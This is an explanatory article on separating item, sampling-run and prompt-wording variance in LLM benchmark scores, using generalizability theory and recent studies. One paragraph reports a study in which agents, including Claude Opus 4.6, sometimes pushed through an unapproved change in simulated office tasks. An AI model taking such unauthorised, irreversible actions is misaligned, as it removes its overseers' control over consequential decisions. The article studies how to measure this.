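# Separating prompt, sampling and item variance in claims about what an AI model can do

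## Background: what one test result samples, and how generalizability theory describes it

Generalizability theory is a statistical framework for judging how far a test result depends on the conditions of the test. Psychologists developed it in the 1960s for tests of people. The mark on a pupil's essay, for example, depends partly on the pupil and partly on the question, the marker and the day. Similarly, a language model's score depends on the model, but also on the choice of questions, the phrasing of the instructions, randomness in how the model generates text, and the grader's judgement. A tester can use the theory to estimate the size of each influence, and then work out whether a result supports a claim about what the model can do in general or only a claim about one answer to one question.

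### Two testers and one model

Suppose two people each try the same language model once to see whether it can debug code. One reports that it can, and the other reports that it cannot. This example and the details below are invented.

| Condition | First tester | Second tester |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A date function that fails in leap years | A web server that freezes when two requests arrive together |
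| Wording | One line: "Fix this bug" | A page of instructions ending in the same request |
| Run | One attempt, a success | One attempt, a failure |
| Version | The model behind the product name in March | The model behind the same name in June |
| Harness | A chat window | A coding tool in which the model can open files and run programs |
| Grader | The function's automatic tests | The tester's own reading of the code |

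An item is one question or task given to a model. A wording is one way of phrasing the instructions around an item without changing what they ask for. A run is one attempt by the model at one item under one wording. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so two runs can differ even when everything else is the same. The version is the exact model and serving set-up that answered, which a provider can change while keeping the product name. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) and a loop in which it can act. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success.

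Six conditions changed at once, so nobody can tell from the two reports which of them caused the results to differ. Each tester has one observation from a very large number that they would have accepted as fair trials of debugging.

### From true scores to universe scores

Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, started from the same point about intelligence tests. A psychologist who reads a child's Stanford-Binet score usually does not care which of two forms of the test the child took, who administered it or on which weekday. The psychologist treats the score as representative of all the scores the child might have got. The more those scores would have varied, the riskier this is.

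Classical test theory, the older approach, splits an observed score into a true score and a single random error. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) describes the newer theory as a way to separate that error into its several sources, using tools from the analysis of variance. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser set out the idea in a 1963 article, which recast reliability as the question of how well one can generalize from one observation to a universe of observations. TheyLater published a book with Nanda, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). According to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), most researchers date the theory from the book, although the work behind it was done mainly in the 1960s.

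Generalizability theory is still in everyday use. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, treat it as one of three prominent theories of measurement error, alongside classical test theory and item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and an item's difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, applies the theory to AI by replacing persons with models, and little else in the mathematics has to change.

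### Facets, universes and designs

A facet is a condition of testing that could have been different, such as the item, the wording, the run or the grader. The student or model under study is the object of measurement. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, do not count it as a facet, because differences between the objects are what the tester hopes to find and not a source of error. A model's version is the object of measurement if the claim is about that exact version, but a facet if the claim is about a product name.

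The universe of generalization is the full set of conditions over which a claim is supposed to hold, and the universe score is the average result over that set. The 1972 book describes the universe score as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". If a grader records each success as 1 and each failure as 0, a model's universe score is its success rate over all of those conditions. Nobody ever observes the universe score, so every test estimates it from a sample.

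The investigator has to choose the universe, and the choice changes what counts as error. Gleser and colleagues give the example of weighing someone. A researcher who wants a typical weight for the day generalizes over hours, scales and observers, so hourly fluctuation is error. If the researcher is instead studying how weight changes from hour to hour, the hour is held fixed and the same fluctuation is what they want to measure. The two debugging testers may differ in this way. If the first means "can fix small faults in short functions" and the second means "can look after a live web server", they are estimating different universe scores. Both may be right, and more testing would not resolve their disagreement.

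A facet is random if its tested conditions stand for a larger set, as when a benchmark's 200 questions are used to measure ability in mathematics. It is fixed if the claim covers only the conditions tested, such as those 200 questions. A facet is hidden if the tester tried only one condition of it, so that its effect cannot show up in the data. Each debugging tester used one wording, and neither could measure the effect of wording without trying a second one, even with a thousand more items. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, teaching material from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), uses Brennan's name for this, "the problem of one", and warns that the resulting reliability and error figures are biased.

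A design can also be crossed, with every model answering the same items, or nested, with each model getting its own. *Generalizability Theory for Randomly Parallel Testing* (2026), for example, applies the theory to examinations in which every examinee receives a different set of items, generated from templates or by AI. Nesting makes effects harder to separate. If each tester uses their own item, wording and grader, a difference between the testers' results could come from any of the three.

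Gleser and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of study, though the same data are often used for both. A generalizability study, or G study, collects results under varied conditions to estimate variance components. Each component is the part of the variation that comes from one facet or one combination of facets. A decision study, or D study, uses those components to predict how precise another test would be, such as one with more items or fewer graders. Cronbach and his co-authors usually recommended a crossed design for the G study because it lets the investigator estimate every component separately.

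### The model for persons by items

The simplest case has one facet. Every person p answers every item i once, with score Xₚᵢ. Let μ be the average over all persons and all items, μₚ the average of person p over all items (the universe score), and μᵢ the average of all persons on item i. Then

Xₚᵢ = μ + (μₚ − μ) + (μᵢ − μ) + (Xₚᵢ − μₚ − μᵢ + μ)

The right-hand side always adds up to Xₚᵢ, so the equation holds without any assumptions about how people or models behave. The first bracket is the person effect, which is positive for a better-than-average person. The second is the item effect, which is positive for an easy item, and the third is the remainder.

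Suppose models as a group succeed on 60% of all items, one model succeeds on 75%, and the group succeeds on only 40% of tries at a certain item. Adding the model's effect and the item's effect to the group average gives this model an expected success rate of 55% on this item (0.60 + 0.15 − 0.20). If it succeeds, the score is 1 and the residual is 0.45. Part of that residual may be an interaction, which is variation that arises only from the combination of model and item, as when a model is unusually good at a particular item. Part may be chance variation between runs. With one run per model and item, the two can't be separated, so Shavelson and Webb give the residual a label that names both the interaction and everything unexplained.

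If persons and items are random samples from their population and universe, the effects are uncorrelated and their variances add:

σ²(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(i) + σ²(pi)

These are the variance components, which analysts can compute from a table of scores by analysis of variance. Brennan points out that the model requires random sampling but not normal distributions. He concedes that the sampling assumption is "seldom if ever literally true" but defends it as a useful idealization. This matters for AI tests because benchmark builders rarely draw questions at random.

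### Relative and absolute error

A tester who averages over n items divides the item-related components by n. How many of them count as error depends on the claim.

"A is better than B" is a relative claim. If both models answered the same items, an unusually hard set lowered both scores by the same amount, and the item effect drops out of the comparison. Only the interaction still misleads, because the set may happen to suit A. Relative error is the gap between how far a model's observed score stands from the group's average on those items and how far its universe score stands from the average of all universe scores. Its variance is

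σ²(δ) = σ²(pi) / n

"A can do this" is an absolute claim, and nothing cancels. Absolute error is the observed score minus the universe score, so a lucky draw of easy items counts in full:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(i) / n + σ²(pi) / n

Each error has its own coefficient, running from 0 to 1. The generalizability coefficient goes with relative error:

Eρ² = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(δ)]

and the dependability coefficient with absolute error:

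Φ = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(Δ)]

Φ can never exceed Eρ², because absolute error includes the item effect as well as everything in relative error. The NCME material notes that Eρ² in this one-facet design is identical to Cronbach's alpha, a long-established index of a test's internal consistency. Alpha for a benchmark therefore describes how reliably the benchmark ranks models.

Relative claims have less error variance than absolute claims only if the design is crossed, meaning that the models take the same items. For two models on the same n items, the error variance of the difference between their scores is 2σ²(pi)/n. If each model gets its own n items, a nested design, the error variance is 2[σ²(i) + σ²(pi)]/n, because one set may be harder than the other. A comparison of model A's score from one tester with model B's score from another is nested, even when both testers describe their tests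 in the same words.

### A science test in California

Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000) works through a real example with two facets, tasks and raters. The data come from a voluntary science assessment that the California Assessment Program ran in 1989–90. Students completed five tasks, such as classifying leaves and identifying an unknown rock, and three raters scored every student on every task from 0 to 4. Shavelson, Baxter and Gao published the analysis in 1993, and Brennan used their variance components to predict the precision of other designs. As before, each component is divided by the number of tasks if it involves tasks, by the number of raters if it involves raters, and by both if it involves both.

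| Source of variation | One task, one rater | Five tasks, three raters | Ten tasks, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | .298 | .298 | .298 |
| Task | .092 | .018 | .009 |
| Rater | .003 | .001 | .003 |
| Student by task | .493 | .099 | .049 |
| Student by rater | .000 | .000 | .000 |
| Task by rater | .002 | .000 | .000 |
| Residual | .148 | .010 | .015 |
| Relative error variance | .64 | .11 | .06 |
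| Absolute error variance | .74 | .13 | .08 |
| Generalizability coefficient | .32 | .73 | .82 |
| Dependability coefficient | .29 | .70 | .80 |

The student-by-task component, .493, is the largest, well above the .298 for differences between students overall. A student who did well with the rocks might do badly with the leaves, and the ranking of students changed a good deal from task to task. Raters hardly mattered. This is why, in the bottom row, ten tasks with one rater reach a dependability of .80 with ten ratings per student, while five tasks with three raters reach only .70 with fifteen. Even with infinitely many raters, the task and student-by-task components would leave the five-task test with an absolute error variance of .117 and a dependability of about .72.

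Brennan reports that almost all published performance assessments show a large person-by-task component. He is more cautious about generalizing the small rater effect, because the raters here were well trained and worked from clear scoring rules. Studies from 1912 and 1913 had found that teachers gave widely different grades to the same essays and geometry answers. Researchers can't infer the proportions of variance for language models from those found among schoolchildren, and have to estimate them separately.

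### Why a claim about one model needs the absolute error

Both coefficients have σ²(p), the variance of universe scores among the persons tested, in the numerator, so they depend on the group taking the test. The ten-task test has an absolute error variance of .0765 before rounding. If the true differences among students were half as large, σ²(p) would fall to a quarter of its value and dependability would drop from .80 to .49. If the differences were twice as large, dependability would rise to .94. In all three groups, the typical student's score differs from the universe score by the same amount, a standard error of about .28 points on the 0-to-4 scale.

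Adding a few weak old models to a leaderboard therefore raises its reliability coefficient but provides no more information about the top model. If only one model is being tested, there is no spread between models, and the coefficient is meaningless. Brennan writes that coefficients of this kind may be of little value where true differences among persons don't matter. To support a claim about one model, we need to know the size of the error itself, in the units of the score.

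He shows how to plan a test that way. With one rater, a 95% interval two points wide around a student's score needs three tasks, and an interval one point wide needs twelve. In his example with a pass mark of 2, eight tasks and one rater, an examiner who wants 95% confidence in each decision can pass only students who score at least 2.6 and fail only those who score 1.4 or below, which leaves the scores in between undecided.

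The formula for σ²(Δ) averages over all persons, but some persons' scores vary more than others'. A tester with a single model can estimate that model's own error variance directly by dividing the variance of its scores across items by the number of items. That variance includes both the item effect and the interaction, as absolute error should. A model that solves 16 of 20 randomly drawn items, with one run each, has an estimated success rate of 80% and a standard error of about 9 percentage points. This standard error includes random variation in the items and runs, but not variation from the wording, the harness or the grader, because the tester never varied them.

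### What happens to the error when a facet is fixed or hidden

Fixing a facet makes results look more precise. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives the example of a made-up investigator, Smith, who plans a writing test with three essay prompts and two raters and wants to measure writing in general. The generalizability coefficient is .74. A colleague, Jones, has the same variance components but intends to use the same three prompts every time. For Jones, the person-by-prompt component is no longer error, because being good at these particular prompts is part of what he wants to measure. It moves into the universe-score variance, and the coefficient rises to .88, but Jones gives up any claim about other prompts. Brennan adds that if every facet were fixed, all error would vanish by definition, which he calls nonsensical.

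Jones makes this transfer knowingly, but when a facet is hidden, the same transfer happens without the analyst noticing. Testing programmes have often reported how well two raters agree on a single task, as though agreement were enough to establish reliability. Because every student has done the same task, the student-by-task component counts as true difference between students. On the California components, this agreement coefficient is about .84. If the task is instead treated as one of many that the examiners might have set, the coefficient for one task and one rater is .32.

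Occasion was hidden in California too, since students met each station once. In later studies of science tasks, which Brennan reviews, students repeated the tasks on another day. Their overall standing changed little between occasions, but how well a student did a given task varied greatly from day to day. This three-way component for person, task and occasion was usually much larger than the person-by-task component. Some of the person-by-task variance in the California analysis may therefore be instability of this kind. The nearest equivalent of an occasion for a language model is a run, and a tester who runs each item once cannot tell a model that always fails an item from one that fails it half the time.

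### Reliability and validity

All of this concerns reliability, the consistency of results over repetitions of a test. Validity is whether the results bear on what the tester claims to measure, and a test can be consistent without being valid. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Similarly, a model used as a grader may tend to prefer whichever of two answers comes first. This bias recurs in every repetition, so it doesn't show up in the variance components. However, if an investigator treats the method of testing as a facet and compares, say, hands-on tasks with short written questions, a large method component is evidence about validity as well as error. Shavelson, Baxter and Gao compared four methods on two science tasks: observing students at work, reading their notebook reports, giving the tasks on a computer and asking short-answer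 questions. The methods did not all agree. Reliability and validity can also conflict. An examiner can shrink the person-by-task component and improve the coefficients by making every task a slight variation on one task, but the results then generalize only to a smaller universe of tasks. For example, twenty near-copies of the leap-year bug would give a very consistent measure, but only of whether a model can fix leap-year bugs.

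## Sampling randomness: different answers to the same prompt

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the logits into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Two runs on the same prompt start from the same probabilities, but they can draw different tokens and so end in different answers.

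Temperature is a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. At temperature T, a token j with logit zⱼ has probability

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1. At T = 2 they become 55% and 45%, and at T = 0.5 they become 69% and 31%. As T approaches zero, the likelier token's probability approaches 100%. "Temperature zero" therefore means that the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

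### Long runs have more places to diverge

Once two runs differ by a single token, the model computes every later probability from different text. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, may generate thousands of tokens. If two runs had a 1% chance of diverging at each step, they would still match 37% of the time after 100 steps, but less than 1% of the time after 500. Runs that diverge can still reach the same result. For example, two runs can phrase their plans differently and both fix the same bug.

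Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much repeated runs differ on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues on which automated tests decide success. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures each, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, two runs on the same issue at its usual temperature typically began to differ at the fifth token. The share of issues solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten repeats, depending on the combination.

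That range understates the variation on any one issue, because luck largely averages out over 500 issues. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of issues on an average run. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. Five attempts would therefore produce both successes and failures on 37% of issues, and a tester who tried one of those issues once could honestly report either result.

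Individual scores can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. The paper attributes this to the many decisions such agents make, such as which application to open first, and to early differences that compound. Scores did vary most on complex tasks that involved several applications, but those tasks are probably harder as well as longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Some runs also fail before the agent makes a real attempt. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs the wrong specialist model, and analyzes such failures separately from variation among genuine attempts.

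### Splitting the variance between items and runs

Let xᵢ be a model's success rate on item i over all the runs it might make there, and let μ be the average of xᵢ over all the items in the universe of generalization. The score on a single run is then

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is the luck of that run and averages zero on every item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random facet. The distance of a score from μ is (xᵢ − μ) + εᵢ. If we square this and average over items and runs, the cross term disappears, because the luck averages zero whatever the value of xᵢ. Two terms remain:

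Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]

The formula is the law of total variance, where σᵢ² is the variance between runs on item i and E is the average over items. Var(x) is the variance between items. When only one model is tested, it includes both the item effect and the interaction between model and item. E[σᵢ²] is the run component, which stays in the residual and can't be estimated separately if each item is run only once.

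If scores are 0 or 1, then σᵢ² = xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), and the total variance is μ(1 − μ) however it divides between run variance and item variance. For example, one model might have a 50% chance of solving each item, while another always solves half of the items and never solves the rest. The first has only run variance and the second has only item variance, but with one run per item, both have an expected score of 50% and the same spread. A second run on each item would show the difference.

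With n items and K runs on each, the variance of the average score is

Var(s̄) = Var(x)/n + E[σᵢ²]/(nK)

Running each item more times shrinks only the second term, the variance between runs. Miller works through a case in which the success rates xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between items is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the average variance between runs is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The total variance is 1/4, so more runs can remove at most two thirds of it. The last column below applies his figures to a test of 100 items.

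| Runs per item | Variance per item | Reduction | Standard error, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | none | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 2/3 | 2.9 points |

A common mistake is to count every run as a new item. Six runs on each of 100 items give 600 answers, and the usual formula for independent answers gives a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 3.3. Miller warns against pooling answers this way. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends such a formula for confidence intervals, although elsewhere it separates the two components correctly.

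They found that the split differs a good deal between models. They ran most agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that call for reasoning and tools. On the hardest level, differences between items accounted for about 30% of the variance in GPT-4o's results and 63% in GPT-5's, and the rest lay between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues read a higher between-item share as a sign of reliability. I'd qualify that, because a model that succeeded on 95% of runs on every item would be reliable but have a share of zero.

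### What temperature zero does to the variance

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run variance, because doing so can increase the variance between items. In his example, a model answers each question on a true/false test with a single token, and its success rates at T = 1 are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets an item right if its success rate was 51%, and always gets it wrong if the rate was 49%. The run variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

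With one run per item, the total variance is 1/4 both at T = 1 and at temperature zero, so setting the temperature to zero gains nothing. With repeated runs, it makes the estimate less precise. On 100 items, many runs at T = 1 would bring the standard error down towards 2.9 points, whereas at temperature zero it stays at 5.0 however often the tester repeats the test.

The average can shift too. In Miller's second example, the success rates are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. At temperature zero, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%, and the variance between items rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. With longer answers the shift is harder to predict, because choosing the most likely token at each step may not produce the most likely final answer. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, in one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of issues at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature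 zero. A second model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at 0.2 and at zero. A result at temperature zero may therefore not hold at the settings people actually use.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same shift between the two components in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise in comparisons between models came from differences between items at a temperature of 0.2 and between runs at 0.8, though the total noise was similar at both temperatures.

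Miller's alternative for single-token answers is to use the probability of the correct token as the score. This removes the run variance without changing the model's behaviour, but it doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering.

Many testers can no longer set the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model accepts a temperature setting or a request for token probabilities only when the user sets its reasoning effort to "none", and otherwise the request returns an error. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported and ignored for Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same behaviour for the newer model. A tester using OpenRouter could set the temperature to zero, see no error, and report a setting that had no effect.

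### Why outputs still differ at temperature zero

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so in theory the same prompt should always give the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

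A model computes its logits from many long sums, and adding the terms in a different order changes the logits slightly. This usually makes no difference, but it can reverse the top two tokens when they are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each answer, and the texts diverged from there.

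Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues point to parallel threads on the chip, whose timing can alter the order of execution. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is mostly not the cause, since the calculations that generate text give identical results whenever the server processes an identical set of requests. But that set varies. A server groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server was. I find this account more convincing for commercial services because the laboratory also tested the remedy.

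Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the routines that depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses matched in full. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimization. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely available program for serving models.

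Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by testing four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% of answers diverged, but the model needed twice the memory and running time.

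In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different outputs from the same model, prompt and hardware by switching between two 16-bit number formats. Their partial fix recalculates the last step more precisely when the leading tokens are nearly tied, but it stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more.

Setting the temperature to zero delays the point at which an agent's runs diverge, but doesn't prevent them from diverging. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, it moved the typical point of divergence for DeepSWE-preview from token 5 to token 56, and scores varied from run to run at least as much as at nonzero temperature. They also describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on one issue from Django, a web framework, that began with the same 93 tokens. One continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched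 a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the issue. We can't be sure that the choice of verb decided the outcome, since the runs could have diverged again at many later points, but they gave opposite results with the same item, wording, model, harness and grader.

### Run noise and item noise when two models are compared

Wang measured both components across whole benchmarks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. For each pair, Wang took the difference between the two models' scores on each question and split its variance by the same law. Run noise exceeded item noise in most of these comparisons. On MATH500, where each model answered each of 500 mathematics problems about 1,000 times, the standard error due to items was typically less than half of that due to runs.

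The gap was widest for two models that began training from the same checkpoint, or saved state. Wang tracked their scores on SWE-bench Verified during training. The standard error due to items was about one sixth of that due to runs, so the item variance was about one thirty-sixth of the run variance. By Wang's calculation, averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size, so more runs are clearly worthwhile in such a comparison.

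This result does not apply to an absolute claim about one model, because the difficulty of the items no longer cancels out. Wang's data also allow a rough estimate for that case. On most benchmarks, many items are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, and Wang found that a U-shaped distribution of success rates, Beta(p, 1 − p), fits well, where p is the model's average success rate. Under that distribution, the run variance of a single model is p(1 − p)/2, which is half the total variance of p(1 − p). The item variance is the other half.

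The results of Bjarnason and colleagues are close to this. DeepSWE-preview's average of 34.4% implies a total variance of about 0.23 per issue. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten repeats of 500 issues, which implies a run variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. Ten repeats give only a rough estimate, but an even split between run and item variance seems a reasonable first guess for a test of this kind, though it will be wrong in some cases. Wang notes that stronger models have more items with success rates near 0 or 1, which raises the share of variance due to items, and that multiple-choice tests near chance level don't follow the pattern. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers.

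### What more runs can and cannot reveal

Testers have to repeat a prompt to find outcomes that happen on some runs and not others. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on simulated office tasks in which an agent could do irreversible damage, for example by pushing through a change that a board had not approved. Across 2,128 runs at a temperature of 0.6, no combination of model and task caused damage every time. Among the 13 combinations in the main development set that did cause damage, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, pushed through the unapproved change on 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

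But rerunning the same items provides no information about other items. The DeepSWE-preview result's standard deviation of 1.5 points describes how much the score would vary between runs on the same 500 issues. For a claim about software issues in general, the standard error of one run is about 2.1 points, and repeating the run indefinitely would only reduce it to about 1.5. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on run noise alone. Those intervals would be right only if the tasks were a fixed facet, like the published questions of a driving theory test.

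The formula for Var(s̄) also shows how to divide a fixed number of attempts between items and repeat runs. When nK is fixed, so is the run term, and only a larger n reduces the error. Mustahsan and colleagues work out a case with 400 attempts in which item variance is five times run variance. Testing 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten items forty times each. If the first debugging tester ran the leap-year bug a thousand times, they would learn the model's success rate on that bug to within about three percentage points, but they would have no results for any other bug.

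## Rewording: how much the prompt and the surrounding software matter

The first debugging tester typed one line, "Fix this bug", and the second wrote a page of instructions. A change of wording like this can help every model on every item, help on some items and hurt on others, or help some models and hurt others. The invented success rates for models A and B below show each effect separately.

| Wording | A, item 1 | A, item 2 | A, average | B, item 1 | B, item 2 | B, average |
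|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Helps everywhere | 90% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Helps only on item 2 | 65% | 75% | 70% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Helps only model B | 70% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

A general effect of rewording raises all scores equally, so no ranking changes. An interaction between item and wording can make item 1 harder than item 2 without changing either model's average. An interaction between model and wording can put model B ahead of model A. Real rewordings usually combine all three effects.

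Testing more items does not reduce every kind of wording error. If one model answers n items in each of v wordings, once per combination, the error variance of its average score is

σ²(i)/n + σ²(w)/v + σ²(iw)/(nv)

Here σ²(i) is the item component, σ²(w) is the wording component, and σ²(iw) combines their interaction with run-to-run randomness. With only one model, σ²(w) includes both the general effect of wording and any effect specific to that model. Suppose that wordings shift a model's average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that everything else has a variance of 0.25 per answer. With a single wording, the standard error is 2.5 points for 1,000 items and 2.1 points for 10,000, and adding more items can't reduce it below 2.

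If two models answer the same items in the same wordings, the general effect cancels out of the comparison. The error variance of the difference between them is

2[σ²(mi)/n + σ²(mw)/v + σ²(miw)/(nv)]

where m stands for the model. The middle term, the interaction between model and wording, again shrinks only if the tester adds wordings.

### Early findings

Early studies reported very large effects. Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and found that accuracy varied by 76 percentage points. Some models moved by up to eight places on the leaderboard when Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) reordered the answer choices in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites both results. *Flaw or Artifact?*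 (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found significant differences in accuracy between versions of a prompt in a large-scale study, and that Voronov and colleagues (2024) found no format that was consistently best across models.

The results on leaderboards and on the best format point to an interaction between model and wording. A wide spread in accuracy alone doesn't, because it could also arise if wording affected all models in the same way. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models choices between two defensible courses of action and counted how often each model took one side. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. Some of those changes go well beyond rewording. Didenko and colleagues also summarize more closely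 related results from PromptEval, a method for estimating scores over many prompts. Across 100 templates for MMLU, scores on the best and worst templates differed by about 10% on average within a subject, but the ranking of models by their average over subjects hardly changed.

### Typing errors, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, altering the questions in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Some alterations damaged words, for example with typing errors. Others padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, or added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase. GPT-4o also paraphrased each question. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original questions to the worst alteration in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

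| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the worst of several, so a typical alteration lowers scores less. Damaged words lowered all eight models' scores by 6 to 10 points. Paraphrasing, which is closest to what most people mean by rewording, lowered scores by less than 1.5 points for every model except GPT-5. That may slightly understate the effect, since Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrases could be easier for other models to read than the originals.

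A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between two models that were almost tied. The average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.63 and 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks, when the prompt contained no worked examples. It was between 0.87 and 0.91 for splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. Alterations such as typing errors can therefore lower scores considerably without changing the order much, while padding changes the order more, even though it barely affects some models.

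Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance of single answers between items and alterations. The alterations accounted for roughly half of it in most of the open-weight models and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Each model answered each altered question only once, so these shares include any random variation between runs, and Romanou and colleagues treat them as upper bounds. A share of half also doesn't mean that half of a benchmark score depends on phrasing. If an alteration turns 10% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, it adds a lot to the variance of single answers but doesn't change the score.

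### How grading can exaggerate sensitivity

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the way testers grade answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates and two kinds of grading. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions counts the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything. In the other method, the model writes an answer and a second language model checks it against the correct one.

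On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of a model called Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional grading, depending on the template. Switching to written answers graded by a model cut the standard deviation from 28 percentage points to half a point. It also made the rankings of four open-weight models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so grading can't be the whole explanation for why rankings vary between templates. On MATH, where the conventional grader already recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, the correlation was 0.96 under both methods.

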